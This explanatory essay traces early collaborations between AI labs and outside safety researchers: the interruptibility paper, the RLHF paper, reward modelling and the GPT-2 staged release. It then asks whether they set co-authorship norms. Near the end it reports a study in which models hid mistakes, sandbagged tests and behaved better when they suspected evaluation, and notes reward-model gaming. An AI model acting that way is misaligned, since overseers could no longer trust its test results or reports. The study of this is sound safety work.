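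Critics reply that RLHF hides problems by teaching models not to do things that look bad. Christiano answers that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or deliberately train a model with weak judges and check its answers with better ones. Wen's experiment did something like the latter, and would hardly have been possible without RLHF to study.

The ambitious methods have developed more slowly. Christiano admits that he expected debate and similar techniques to show interesting results with models about a hundredth the size they turned out to need. Researchers could therefore have worked on something else until others developed RLHF, which he calls the most compelling argument against the impact of his work.

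The evidence since then has not helped his case much. Irving described experiments at OpenAI in which Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems before a judge who did not know the answer. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw in it. Irving told Reed that nobody has a good solution to this, and that when models debate, their reasoning breaks down after a few turns. The labs' plans still depend on methods like these, so the work could prove useful.

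### Without the 2017 paper

Some evidence suggests that RLHF would have been developed even if OpenAI and DeepMind had never run the experiment, though nobody can know for certain. The main ideas had been in print since 2012. Christiano told Patel that he expected RLHF to happen at some point anyway and that his work was "mostly a case of acceleration". He named John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, as someone who would have done this or something equally good.

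Habryka was not convinced, because Schulman had safety motives too and had co-written "Concrete Problems". Anthropic was the only other lab he could think of that had its own RLHF system before ChatGPT, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. DeepMind had used RLHF for Sparrow, but Irving had brought his experience of it from OpenAI. So the early adopters mostly trace back to one small group. That could be because nobody else was interested, or because others were a year or two behind and had no need to invent RLHF once it existed.

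Another commenter argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers who did it first achieved nothing, and if not, they are responsible for the acceleration. Christiano replied, correctly, that doing something sooner matters. But bringing RLHF forward by a year gives companies an extra year to sell what it improves, as well as giving safety researchers an extra year to study its failures. The paper did good on balance only if the researchers made better use of the extra time than the companies did.

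The 2017 paper's effect on capability is so far better documented than its effect on safety. RLHF went into a product with 100 million users within six years of the Atari experiments, while the oversight methods it was supposed to lead to remain unreliable. The effect on safety may still be larger, because a few weeks' acceleration would matter little if those methods eventually work on systems that people cannot check for themselves.

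## Who employed and paid the authors, and how independent they were

Christiano, who has made the most detailed case that RLHF helped safety, also helped to develop it at OpenAI. That does not make him wrong, but it raises the question of how far any of the authors of the three joint papers stood apart from the labs. So far, an independent researcher has meant one whose employer does not build leading AI systems. Employers are easy to look up, but a researcher with the right employer can still depend on a lab in other ways. It helps to ask five questions:

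- Who employs the researcher?
- Who pays for the work?
- Who controls access to the systems the researcher needs?
- Who can stop publication?
- Who picks the problem?

Access to a lab's systems hardly mattered yet. "Safely Interruptible Agents" consists of definitions and proofs, and "Concrete Problems" is mostly a review, so neither required anything that only a lab had. The 2017 experiments used simulators that other researchers could get, and Rahtz later rebuilt the system cheaply. Access became a serious constraint only once the leading systems were large language models that labs kept on their own servers.

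It is much harder to find out who could have stopped publication. None of the three papers mentions a contract or a right of veto. Amodei and colleagues thank the Google Brain team for "encouraging us to publish this work", which suggests that the lab's opinion counted. Google used such a power in November 2020, when it told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of language models or take the Google employees' names off it. Joint papers also give each side a practical veto, since neither can publish under both names without the other's agreement.

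In the table, "not stated" means that neither the papers nor the organisations' own accounts give an answer.

| Author and year | Employer | Source of money | Lab access needed | Who could stop publication | Origin of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau, 2016 | DeepMind | Not stated, presumably DeepMind | None | Not stated | Shared with Armstrong |
| Armstrong, 2016 | FHI, also signed for MIRI | Fellowship named after Alexander Tamas | None | Not stated | His own work since 2010 |
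| Amodei, Olah and Mané, 2016 | Google Brain | Not stated, presumably Google | None | Not stated, but Google Brain encouraged publication | Not stated |
| Schulman, 2016 | OpenAI | Not stated, presumably OpenAI | None | Not stated | Not stated |
| Steinhardt, 2016 | Stanford | Not stated | None | Not stated | Partly his own earlier writing |
| Christiano, 2016 | Berkeley, with some contract work | FLI grant and contract work | None | Not stated | Partly his own earlier writing |
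| Christiano and Amodei, 2017 | OpenAI | Not stated, presumably OpenAI | Little | Not stated | Close to a problem on their 2016 list |
| Brown, 2017 | OpenAI during the work | Not stated, presumably OpenAI | Little | Not stated | Not stated |
| Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017 | DeepMind, with Leike also an FHI associate | Not stated, presumably DeepMind | Little | Not stated | Not stated |

Ten of the twelve authors worked for a lab on at least one of the papers. The exceptions are Armstrong and Steinhardt.

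### Armstrong and the meetings with DeepMind

Armstrong comes closest to being independent on all five counts. His paper with Orseau lists two affiliations for him, FHI and MIRI. MIRI introduced him as a research associate, while Pickles, writing for Oxford, called him FHI's Alexander Tamas Fellow in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning. Tamas is a technology investor, and the paper's acknowledgements thank him by name before thanking "many people" at FHI, MIRI and DeepMind. Neither FHI nor MIRI built leading AI systems, so listing both did not make Armstrong less independent, though it made a paper by two people look like the work of three organisations.

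The paper was part of a regular exchange between DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). According to FHI's review of 2016, researchers from the two organizations met every week and held a joint seminar on technical AI safety every month, alternating between Oxford and London. At the latest seminar before the review, Orseau gave an overview of his work on models of agents. Owain Evans of FHI then led a discussion of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a proposal from Russell's group in which a robot works with a person while learning what the person wants. An update on the first three months of 2017 (Future of Humanity Institute, 2017) mentions the monthly seminars but not the weekly meetings.

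These were conversations between researchers about published or forthcoming ideas. Neither account mentions DeepMind paying FHI or letting FHI staff examine unreleased systems. This arrangement helped FHI stay independent but limited what it could learn, because a seminar on a paper from Berkeley reveals little about how DeepMind trains its agents.

FHI depended on DeepMind for publicity. In its review, FHI boasted that the interruptibility paper had appeared in more than a hundred media articles and that Hassabis and Legg had pinned tweets about it. This gave FHI some reason to soften its criticism of DeepMind, though nothing suggests that it ever suppressed any.

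### Christiano between Berkeley and OpenAI

Christiano is harder to classify in 2016. He signed "Concrete Problems" as a researcher at Berkeley, where he was a graduate student. According to the acknowledgements, an FLI grant supported him, and he did a minority of the work at OpenAI and as a contractor for Theiss Research, a nonprofit that administers research grants. He was therefore mostly independent by the definition used so far, despite his work at OpenAI.

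The grant that let Christiano work outside the labs was not entirely separate from them. Kumar reported that Musk and Open Philanthropy funded the programme it came from. Most of the money came from Musk, one of OpenAI's founders. Most of the programme's projects were due to start by September 2015, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* (2015), and by March 2017 Christiano was a researcher at OpenAI.

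Even so, the grant seems to have left him free to choose his subject. Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) describes his topic as how people can supervise increasingly powerful AIs, which is very close to scalable oversight. The paper also says that informal posts by two of its authors, Steinhardt and Christiano, inspired parts of it. Four of the six authors worked at labs, but the two at universities had more influence on the choice of problems than their number suggests.

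"Concrete Problems" had six authors, none of whom worked at DeepMind, although at least one press report misleadingly counted the company among the contributors. Amodei and colleagues thank nine people for detailed feedback, including Legg and Orseau of DeepMind. In a footnote, they also credit Greg Wayne, another DeepMind researcher, with suggesting a "reward autoencoder", which would train an agent to act in ways that make its goal easy for an observer to guess. Researchers often help colleagues elsewhere like this without becoming co-authors or committing their employers to anything.

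The authors also thank people at the outside institutes for discussions, including Toby Ord of FHI and Jessica Taylor of MIRI, along with Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy, one of the field's main funders. Outsiders therefore contributed more to "Concrete Problems" than its author list shows.

### The 2017 paper had no outside institute

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" was a collaboration between two rival labs. It lists no outside institute, so it is not an example of a lab working with independent researchers. The closest it comes to outside involvement is that Evans, from FHI, read a draft.

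Christiano and colleagues list Tom Brown's affiliation differently in two versions of their paper. One version gives a private email address and no employer. The conference version places him at Google Brain, with a footnote explaining that he did the work while at OpenAI. Without the footnote, the paper would appear to come from three labs, when Google Brain seems only to have hired Brown afterwards.

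Leike listed DeepMind as his only affiliation, although he was also a research associate at FHI. He told Wiblin and Harris that he had spent about six months at FHI as a postdoctoral researcher. He had gone there to do theory, but came to think that experiments were more valuable and that DeepMind, where he already knew people, was a better place to do them. While at FHI, he won a student prize for a theoretical paper he had written with Orseau and others.

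Armstrong and Leike each had two affiliations, but Leike's second one is much weaker evidence about his independence. DeepMind employed Leike, and his team worked on DeepMind's projects. His link with FHI kept it in touch with DeepMind, and in 2018 he said DeepMind's safety team was still collaborating with FHI. There is no sign that this link gave FHI a say over his research or what DeepMind published.

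### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

Three months before the preference paper came out, Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, to be paid at $10 million a year. According to Open Philanthropy (2017), the money was for general support and came with a role in running the lab. Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director at the time, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and expected to argue for work on alignment where there was promising work to do, close analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

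OpenAI had originally asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal. Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant depended more on the partnership than on what the money would buy. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. It also hoped to improve OpenAI's connections with groups such as FHI.

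The announcement ends with unusually frank disclosures. Amodei and Christiano, both at OpenAI by then, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI's staff had reviewed the text before publication.

None of this shows that anyone acted improperly, and Open Philanthropy says it consulted several other organisations, including labs and safety groups. But it named OpenAI and DeepMind as the two organisations that best met its criteria "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". It does not say which advisers it asked. Two of its technical advisers worked for OpenAI, which was about to receive the money, so the grant is poor evidence of how a detached observer would have judged OpenAI. Readers know about these relationships only because Open Philanthropy disclosed them. It generally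 stopped including such disclosures in its grant announcements that August.

Open Philanthropy was also a major funder of the outside institutes:

- Russell's centre at Berkeley received $5,555,550 over five years, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*.
- MIRI received $3.75 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*.
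- FHI received about £1.7 million in early 2017. It expected to spend about £1.3 million that year.

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $10 million a year, eight times what it gave MIRI and nine times what it gave the Berkeley centre. Yet the institutes probably depended on Open Philanthropy more than OpenAI did. Open Philanthropy noted that OpenAI had other significant sources of money, and that it was less comfortable with its share of the funding at other organisations in the field. An institute that criticised OpenAI in 2018 would have been criticising an organisation that its own main donor helped to govern. Looking only at who employed a researcher would miss this connection, though it need not have silenced anyone.

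Christiano also funded research on a small scale. In August 2017, he offered about $120,000 for independent alignment researchers at $10,000 a month, enough to support one person for a year (Christiano 2017, *Funding for alignment research*). He stressed that the money was unrelated to any organisation that employed him, but some would-be independent researchers were still applying for money to a person who worked at a lab.

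It is unclear what Karnofsky's board seat achieved. After Musk left the board in early 2018, OpenAI named four directors, including Karnofsky, so the seat gave him some influence. In an interview quoted in *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, Karnofsky later described it as a way to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early stage, and acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world on balance. He left the board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership concretely changed what OpenAI did, but it does not seem to have published an answer.

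### Where the authors went

Four of the twelve authors held positions outside the labs at some point in 2016. By mid-2017, Christiano and Leike had moved to labs, while Armstrong and Steinhardt had not. Armstrong later left FHI and co-founded the company Aligned AI. Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley and co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that studies and tests AI systems.

Most of the others moved from one lab to another. Amodei left Google Brain for OpenAI soon after "Concrete Problems", and Olah and Brown also went from Google to OpenAI. All three co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Schulman stayed at OpenAI until 2024, then spent some months at Anthropic before joining the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Orseau and Legg stayed at DeepMind, where Martic helped Leike write the 2018 agenda on reward modelling. Mané left Google and started an open-source software project.

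The moves into labs arguably reduced outside scrutiny. FHI had only about 24 people in 2016, including associates and support staff, so every technical researcher who left was a significant loss. Employees are also less free to criticise. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to threaten departing staff with the loss of equity they had already earned unless they promised not to disparage the company.

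But there was little outside scrutiny to lose in 2016. None of the three papers examines a lab's products or conduct, and Armstrong's work with DeepMind was never meant to. The moves instead took away people who might have become well-informed outside critics later, when labs' products affected millions of people.

Jan Leike told Wiblin and Harris that people who try to become independent safety researchers early on tend not to be very successful, and recommended getting established research training first. By the end of 2019 he went further, arguing in the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019) that anyone working on alignment should want to be part of the project that builds human-level AI. He thought developers could not add safety at a late stage, and doubted that theoretical work alone could guide their decisions well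 enough.

Leike gained influence over research. In 2019 he led one of the three teams in DeepMind's technical safety group. According to a later 80,000 Hours interview, he became OpenAI's head of alignment in 2021. In 2023 he began co-leading its new Superalignment team, which the company promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. He could hardly have directed work on that scale if he had stayed at FHI.

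Joining OpenAI let Leike do research that few outsiders could have done, but it did not give him control over the company's priorities. He resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had come second to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI broke up the team, and Leike joined Anthropic. He made these criticisms publicly only as he was leaving, which also supports the worry about scrutiny.

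Christiano's career does not fully fit either account. He left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. By then he had first-hand knowledge of how a lab worked, which he could not have gained at Berkeley in 2016.

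## Other joint work before 2020: reports, research agendas and access to models

The three best-known joint papers are ordinary research papers whose authors had different employers, but labs and outsiders also worked together in less familiar ways. DeepMind wrote a research agenda with an intern from an outside institute, two British institutes brought OpenAI into a report on the misuse of AI, and OpenAI let academics study a language model before releasing it to the public.

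### Recursive reward modelling

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling", DeepMind's 2018 agenda, addresses the main limit of learning from human preferences, which is that people cannot judge some work unaided. Leike and colleagues give the example of training an agent to write a fantasy novel. Training the Atari agents had required thousands of human judgements, and for the novel-writing agent each judgement would require reading a book.

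They propose training assistants first. One assistant summarises the plot, another checks the grammar, and others report on how the characters develop and how well the prose flows. Most educated people could do these jobs, so they can also judge the results, and ordinary reward modelling is enough to train the assistants. The user then judges each new novel with the help of the assistants' reports, and those judgements train the novelist's reward model.

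In the general scheme, agent A₁ learns from people alone, and each later agent Aₖ learns from people helped by the previous agent, Aₖ₋₁. For example, an agent that writes novels might help people judge an agent that plans a ten-book series. People do a smaller share of the judging at each level, so they have to trust the assisting agents more.

All this works only if a result is easier to judge than to produce, which isn't always true. If an agent answers a hard question with "yes", the user can't judge the answer without solving the problem. Leike and colleagues reply that the user can also ask for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to think up.

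They support this with an analogy from the theory of computation, which they credit to Irving's work on debate. Finding a round trip that visits every town on a road map exactly once can take a computer an enormous amount of time, but checking a proposed trip is quick. In ordinary reward modelling, the agent likewise looks for some behaviour x that the user will approve, written φ(x). With one level of assistance, the problem becomes

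∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

which we can read as "there is a novel x such that, whatever criticism y an assistant makes, the user still approves". Further levels add more alternations of "there is" and "for every". Since mathematicians can write almost any statement they care about in this form, Leike and colleagues suggest that the method could cover a very wide range of tasks. But the analogy assumes that the user's final check is reliable, and in OpenAI's debate experiments a complicated argument could defeat the judge.

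The user also has to divide up the judging without leaving anything out. If no assistant checks whether the novelist copied its plot from another book, training won't discourage plagiarism. Mistakes may also build up. If each level worked 95% of the time and a single failure ruined the result, ten levels would succeed only about 60% of the time. Leike and colleagues hoped that agents trained to look for mistakes might make errors shrink from level to level, but left this an open question.

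### An intern as the outside author

David Krueger, the second of the agenda's six authors, is the only one with an affiliation outside DeepMind. He was also affiliated with Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. According to a footnote, he did the work during an internship at DeepMind, so he was closer to a temporary employee than to an independent researcher.

Leike and colleagues do not state who did what. Krueger's place in the author list suggests he contributed substantially, since machine learning papers often rank authors by contribution, but it doesn't show whether he supplied ideas, text or both. He already knew the subject, having written a 2016 workshop paper with Leike, Owain Evans of FHI and John Salvatier about agents that incur a penalty when they observe their rewards, which is close to the problem of expensive human feedback.

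Leike and colleagues thank 38 people for detailed feedback, including outsiders such as Bostrom and Ord of FHI and Christiano and Amodei of OpenAI. They got an early look at plans that DeepMind went on to pursue. According to the Future of Life Institute's notes to its 2019 interview with Leike, his research was still focused on recursive reward modelling.

The agenda also gives outsiders the role of judging whether a system can be trusted, which Krueger did not have. Leike and colleagues proposed "safety certificates", meaning evidence that could persuade a third party to trust a system, such as the system's score on a test that the third party keeps secret.

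### A report on misuse

People outside the AI labs did most of the work on *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report on how criminals, terrorists and governments could use AI to do harm. It covers hacking, attacks with drones and other machines, and the use of AI for propaganda and surveillance, but not unintended harm, which is the subject of "Concrete Problems".

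The report lists its 26 authors in order of contribution. Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of CSER come first, and nine others were from the same two institutes. Jack Clark (third on the list), Michael Page and Amodei worked at OpenAI. The rest included academics, an Open Philanthropy employee, and people from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group), the Center for a New American Security (a defence think tank) and the security company Endgame. An FLI grant paid for part of the work.

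The report began with a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the organisers invited specialists in counter-terrorism and law enforcement as well as AI. After introductory talks, the participants split into groups to think of ways to misuse AI, and then of possible defences. On the second day a smaller group voted on which measures looked useful and practical, and the vote helped decide the report's focus. Brundage, Avin and others then sent a draft to everyone who had attended. The workshop followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they hear but not who said it, so outsiders can't tell what the labs' staff argued for.

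Seven of the 36 participants worked for companies or labs developing AI: three at DeepMind, two at OpenAI, and one each at Google and Microsoft. Only the two from OpenAI signed the report. Brundage and colleagues do not explain why the other five didn't, though they warn that participants did not necessarily endorse the findings. A company may be willing to send staff to a private discussion but reluctant to publicly endorse advice on what its researchers should publish.

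That advice was the part of the report that mattered most for later joint work. Machine learning researchers normally published their methods, often with the code. Brundage and colleagues asked whether they should sometimes delay or withhold results, as security researchers do when they give a company time to fix a flaw before announcing it. They suggested studying several alternatives to full publication:

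- Researchers could assess the risks of a result before publishing it, and then decide how much to release. A rough description is harder to misuse than source code with a trained model and instructions.
- A company could let people use a system on its servers without giving them the code. It could then limit how much they used it and take legal action against abusers.
- Developers could share a result only with organisations that met agreed standards of security and ethics.

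One of their examples was software that imitates a particular person's voice. Criminals could use it to deceive people, but security researchers could use it to test defences.

Brundage and colleagues did not recommend any of these measures outright. They stressed that openness helps researchers build on one another's work, and warned against using fear of misuse as an excuse for secrecy that protects a company's commercial interests. They said anyone who withheld results should publicly explain why. Some people at the workshop thought the concentration of power in a few organisations was a bigger threat than misuse, and keeping systems on company servers could increase that concentration.

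### Early access to GPT-2

A year later, OpenAI tried some of these ideas on GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It had built versions with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters. In February 2019 it released only the smallest, because it feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. It released the others in May, August and November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is OpenAI's account of the process. Brundage had helped propose such measures while at FHI and was now carrying them out as an OpenAI employee.

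OpenAI chose four outside partners:

- Cornell University studied whether people believe disinformation written by a language model.
- The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might misuse GPT-2.
- The University of Oregon worked on "bias probes", inputs designed to bring out a model's prejudices.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied how well statistical methods can detect GPT-2's writing after someone has trained it further on specialised text.

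Partners received the model itself, a secure interface for generating text with it, or both. Solaiman and colleagues do not specify which partner got what.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell worked with Miles McCain of the group Politiwatch. OpenAI generated 300 news stories with each of the three larger versions, all from the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean ship. For each version, 200 people read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the stories averaged 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. Some readers suspected fake news, but none suggested that a machine had written the story.

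The difference between the two largest versions was not statistically significant, and OpenAI wrote that the small increase made it more inclined to release the largest. This reasoning is weaker than it looks, because releasing a series of versions makes each step look small. OpenAI was comparing the largest version with the 774-million version, which it had already released. The increase over the version released in May was more than four times as large. Kreps and McCain also expected the difference between the two largest versions to become significant with more readers.

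MIT Technology Review reported that readers in an earlier Cornell study took GPT-2's stories for genuine news nearly as often as they did real New York Times articles. But the researchers had used only the most readable three or four of every 20 stories, so the result depended on human selection as well as on GPT-2.

The CTEC team further trained GPT-2 on texts from four extremist movements: white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist. Each model's output used its movement's vocabulary and was mostly consistent with its views. But the arguments could become incoherent, and the white supremacist model produced a passage attacking Christianity, probably because its training text had quoted such views to refute them.

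The team then tried a detector based on GROVER, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. In a small test, the further training made GPT-2's writing much harder to detect, but the detector hardly ever mistook human writing for a machine's. The team argued that if it flagged even 1% or 2% of a network's posts, experts would have grounds for suspicion. This argument holds only if false alarms are much rarer than 1%, which a small test can't establish. CTEC's account does not give the size of the model it used, and smaller versions were already public, so the experiment may not have needed early access.

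In August, OpenAI wrote that its partners' continuing analysis would factor into its decision on whether to release the largest version. When it released that version in November, it published results from Cornell and CTEC but said the work at Oregon and Texas was still under way. It also relied on its own monitoring of online forums, where it found some discussion of misuse but little sign of anyone attempting it.

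### The terms of access

OpenAI published a summary of its standard agreement for the GPT-2 partnerships, which shows who could stop publication. There is no such record for the three joint papers. Partners could use the model only for purposes that OpenAI had approved. They had to report on their research every four weeks and submit any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. They also needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. The summary mentions no outside referee for disputes about what counted as safety. The agreement limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's.

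Armstrong had worked with DeepMind as a co-author on a problem of his own, whereas OpenAI's partners examined a model that OpenAI had already trained and needed its permission to publish their findings. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) raised the concern that people with early access might seem at risk of losing it if they shared unflattering results, and proposed that a neutral board decide who gets access. There is no sign that OpenAI suppressed anything about GPT-2, and CTEC's findings were not flattering.

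Kreps, McCain and the three CTEC researchers reported their experiments in appendices, but they are also among the 15 authors of the main report, in which OpenAI justifies releasing the model they had tested. This makes them look less detached from OpenAI.

### How machine learning researchers responded

Researchers disagreed about restricting publication after OpenAI tried it. OpenAI's staged release "sparked debate among some", while others still recommended the tactic, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). GROVER's developers released their model in steps and gave other researchers early access, but also argued that publishing large models helps people defend against them. The AI company Hugging Face kept some of its models private. Salesforce published its model after trying a review process based on discussions at the Partnership on AI, an association of companies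 and nonprofits.

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish a copy of GPT-2 but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen at Brown University did publish a copy, partly to show that it was possible. They did so before OpenAI released its largest version, so other people had the capability for part of the nine months that OpenAI held that version back.

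These responded to OpenAI's decision, and at most indirectly to the 2018 report on misuse. Most of the examples also come from Solaiman and colleagues, who had a reason to present OpenAI's caution as part of a trend.

### What the outsiders gave and received

| Joint work | What outsiders contributed | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptibility paper, 2016 | Half the authorship and much of the idea | Publicity and standing |
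| Misuse report, 2018 | Most of the ideas and labour | OpenAI's expertise and support |
| Reward modelling agenda, 2018 | An intern's labour, probably some ideas, and comments | Experience inside DeepMind, and an early look at its plans |
| GPT-2 partnerships, 2019 | Scrutiny and legitimacy | Early access, and authorship for some |

Labs and independent researchers could each lend the other credibility. AI researchers would have found it easier to dismiss advice about publishing less if no lab had signed the misuse report. With GPT-2, OpenAI needed the support, and tests by universities made its decision to release the model look less like a company's approval of its own product.

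GPT-2 is the only case in the table in which outsiders examined a lab's system, and the only one known to have involved a contract. The two facts are probably connected, because outsiders who want to test an unreleased model depend on its owner, while those who bring ideas need little from a lab. The outsiders best placed to find faults in a lab's work therefore also had to accept the most control from the lab.

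The three best-known papers were not typical of this wider range of work. Only the interruptibility paper was a roughly equal partnership between a lab and an outside institute. "Concrete Problems" looks more like the reward modelling agenda, since most of its authors worked at labs and many outsiders commented on it. The 2017 preference paper, like its 2018 follow-up, was a project between labs. All three deal with systems that fail to do what their designers want. By 2018, outsiders were also working with labs on deliberate misuse, where specialists in terrorism or disinformation had knowledge that the labs lacked.

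The most common kind of joint work was probably conversation, such as the regular meetings between FHI and DeepMind or comments on each other's drafts. Conversation leaves few records, so nobody can say how common it was. The three papers were more typical of joint work in who took part. Amodei co-wrote two of them and the misuse report, and Steinhardt co-wrote "Concrete Problems" and the misuse report. Leike co-wrote the preference paper, led the reward modelling agenda and attended the Oxford workshop. Much of the work depended on a small group of people who already knew one another, although more than a dozen organisations were formally involved.

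## Whether the joint papers set later norms for co-authorship

Labs and outside researchers have continued to write safety papers together since 2019. Whether the early joint papers set norms for this later work depends partly on what counts as a norm.

A norm is a practice that people expect of one another, a habit is something they merely tend to do, and a written rule is something that one party has set down and can enforce. One way to tell a norm from a habit is to see whether people object when someone departs from it. If a lab that usually announces its papers on a Tuesday picks a Friday one week, nobody objects, so announcing on Tuesdays is only a habit. OpenAI's demand that its GPT-2 partners submit manuscripts 30 days early was a written rule. When Google intervened over Gebru's paper in 2020, thousands of Google employees and outside academics signed a letter of protest. They evidently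 expected a company to let its researchers publish, which makes that a norm.

### What the early papers had in common

The three joint papers and their announcements show four practices that later teams could have copied:

- Joint bylines: researchers with different employers signed a single text.
- Open publication: anyone could read the papers free of charge, and the 2017 paper gave enough detail for Rahtz to rebuild the system.
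- Paired announcements: DeepMind announced the preference paper on 12 June 2017 and OpenAI on 13 June. Each named the other lab's researchers.
- Thanks to employers: Amodei and colleagues thanked Google Brain for encouraging them to publish, and Christiano and colleagues thanked OpenAI and DeepMind for supporting and encouraging their collaboration.

Neither the labs nor the independent researchers published any terms for their collaborations, so later teams could copy how the papers listed authors, but not any agreement on who could change a paper or stop its publication.

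DeepMind hoped to set an example. Leike and colleagues wrote in 2017 that safety research had to be open and collaborative for best practices to spread as widely as possible, and gave this as the reason for working with OpenAI. They probably meant practices for building safe systems rather than for co-authorship.

The claim that these papers created later norms for co-authorship has three premises:

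- Later teams did the same things.
- The practices were not already ordinary in machine learning.
- Later teams took them from these papers and not from somewhere else.

The claim needs all three.

### Two joint projects of 2025

Two projects from 2025 show how far the practices recurred. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six were already publicly available, but each company relaxed some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the other's tests. Anthropic's tests put a model through long, high-stakes simulations. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic argued that such tests work better when organisations compare notes, because no single team can think of every useful scenario.

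Each company published its own report on 27 August 2025, and neither report had authors from both, so the project produced no joint paper. Writing separately let each company word its findings as it liked. Some findings went against the interest of the company that published them. In its tests, Anthropic found o3 better aligned than Claude Opus 4, its own leading model at the time. Still, each company chose the tests it ran and knew that its rival was about to publish a report on its models.

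The cooperation was also narrow. A few weeks before the reports came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety testing.

The other project looks much more like the papers of 2016 and 2017. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Bronson Schoen of Apollo was first author and Evgenia Nitishinskaya of OpenAI was second. The team tested whether extra training could stop a model from acting covertly, for instance by hiding a mistake or deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against deception before acting, and the team compared the models' behaviour before and after this training. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions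 in o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%.

Apollo's researchers could study the specially trained models and their written reasoning, which OpenAI normally hides from its customers. In that reasoning, the models often wrote that they might be in a test, and the team showed that they behaved better when they thought so. The study's main caveat, which OpenAI's employees also signed, is therefore that part of the fall from 13% may reflect models that had noticed the test.

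Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions two more joint studies with OpenAI. One found that, as reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what users ask for or what OpenAI's leaders say they want.

Joint bylines and open publication have lasted among at least some labs and outside groups. But nobody seems to have complained when OpenAI and Anthropic wrote separate reports on a joint project. People apparently expect co-writers to share a byline, but do not expect every joint project to produce a joint paper.

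### Company and university papers before 2016

That expectation is much older than the three joint papers. In 2012, eleven researchers from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM published an overview of neural networks for speech recognition, subtitled "The Shared Views of Four Research Groups". Three of the four groups belonged to companies that competed in speech recognition, so rivals had also published together before 2017.

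Researchers from different institutions had already written together about how machine learning fails. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Christian Szegedy and colleagues at Google, Facebook, New York University and the University of Montreal, showed that changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice can make a network misclassify it. Amodei and colleagues later relied on the same weakness when they warned that an agent might fool a neural network that judges its work.

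Broader counts suggest that these joint papers were not unusual. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. These figures overstate collaboration because they include papers written entirely inside companies. An earlier study by Ahmed and Wahed examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that after 2012 companies published more AI research both on their own and with universities, mostly elite ones. Stanford and Berkeley, the two universities on the "Concrete Problems" byline, are among the most elite in computer science.

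Joint bylines were therefore not unusual in machine learning as a whole. In 2016, labs may have rarely written papers with institutes that existed to study the dangers of AI, partly because there were so few such institutes. But only the interruptibility paper was a collaboration of that kind. "Concrete Problems" was a collaboration between labs and universities, and the preference paper was one between two labs. Both kinds of partnership were already familiar.

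Most companies with a blog will announce a paper that their employees helped write. A paper shared by two companies is therefore likely to get two announcements, whether or not anyone has set a precedent.

### What later teams could have taken from the papers

The best evidence that later teams followed the early papers' example would be statements from those teams, but there are few. Leike and colleagues said in advance that they wanted good practice to spread, but no later team seems to have said that it shared authorship because the teams of 2016 and 2017 had done so.

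Researchers cite both papers often, but the citations don't show whether the papers set norms for co-authorship. Researchers cite "Concrete Problems" for its list of safety problems and the 2017 paper for its reward model, and they would cite both the same way if each had come from a single lab.

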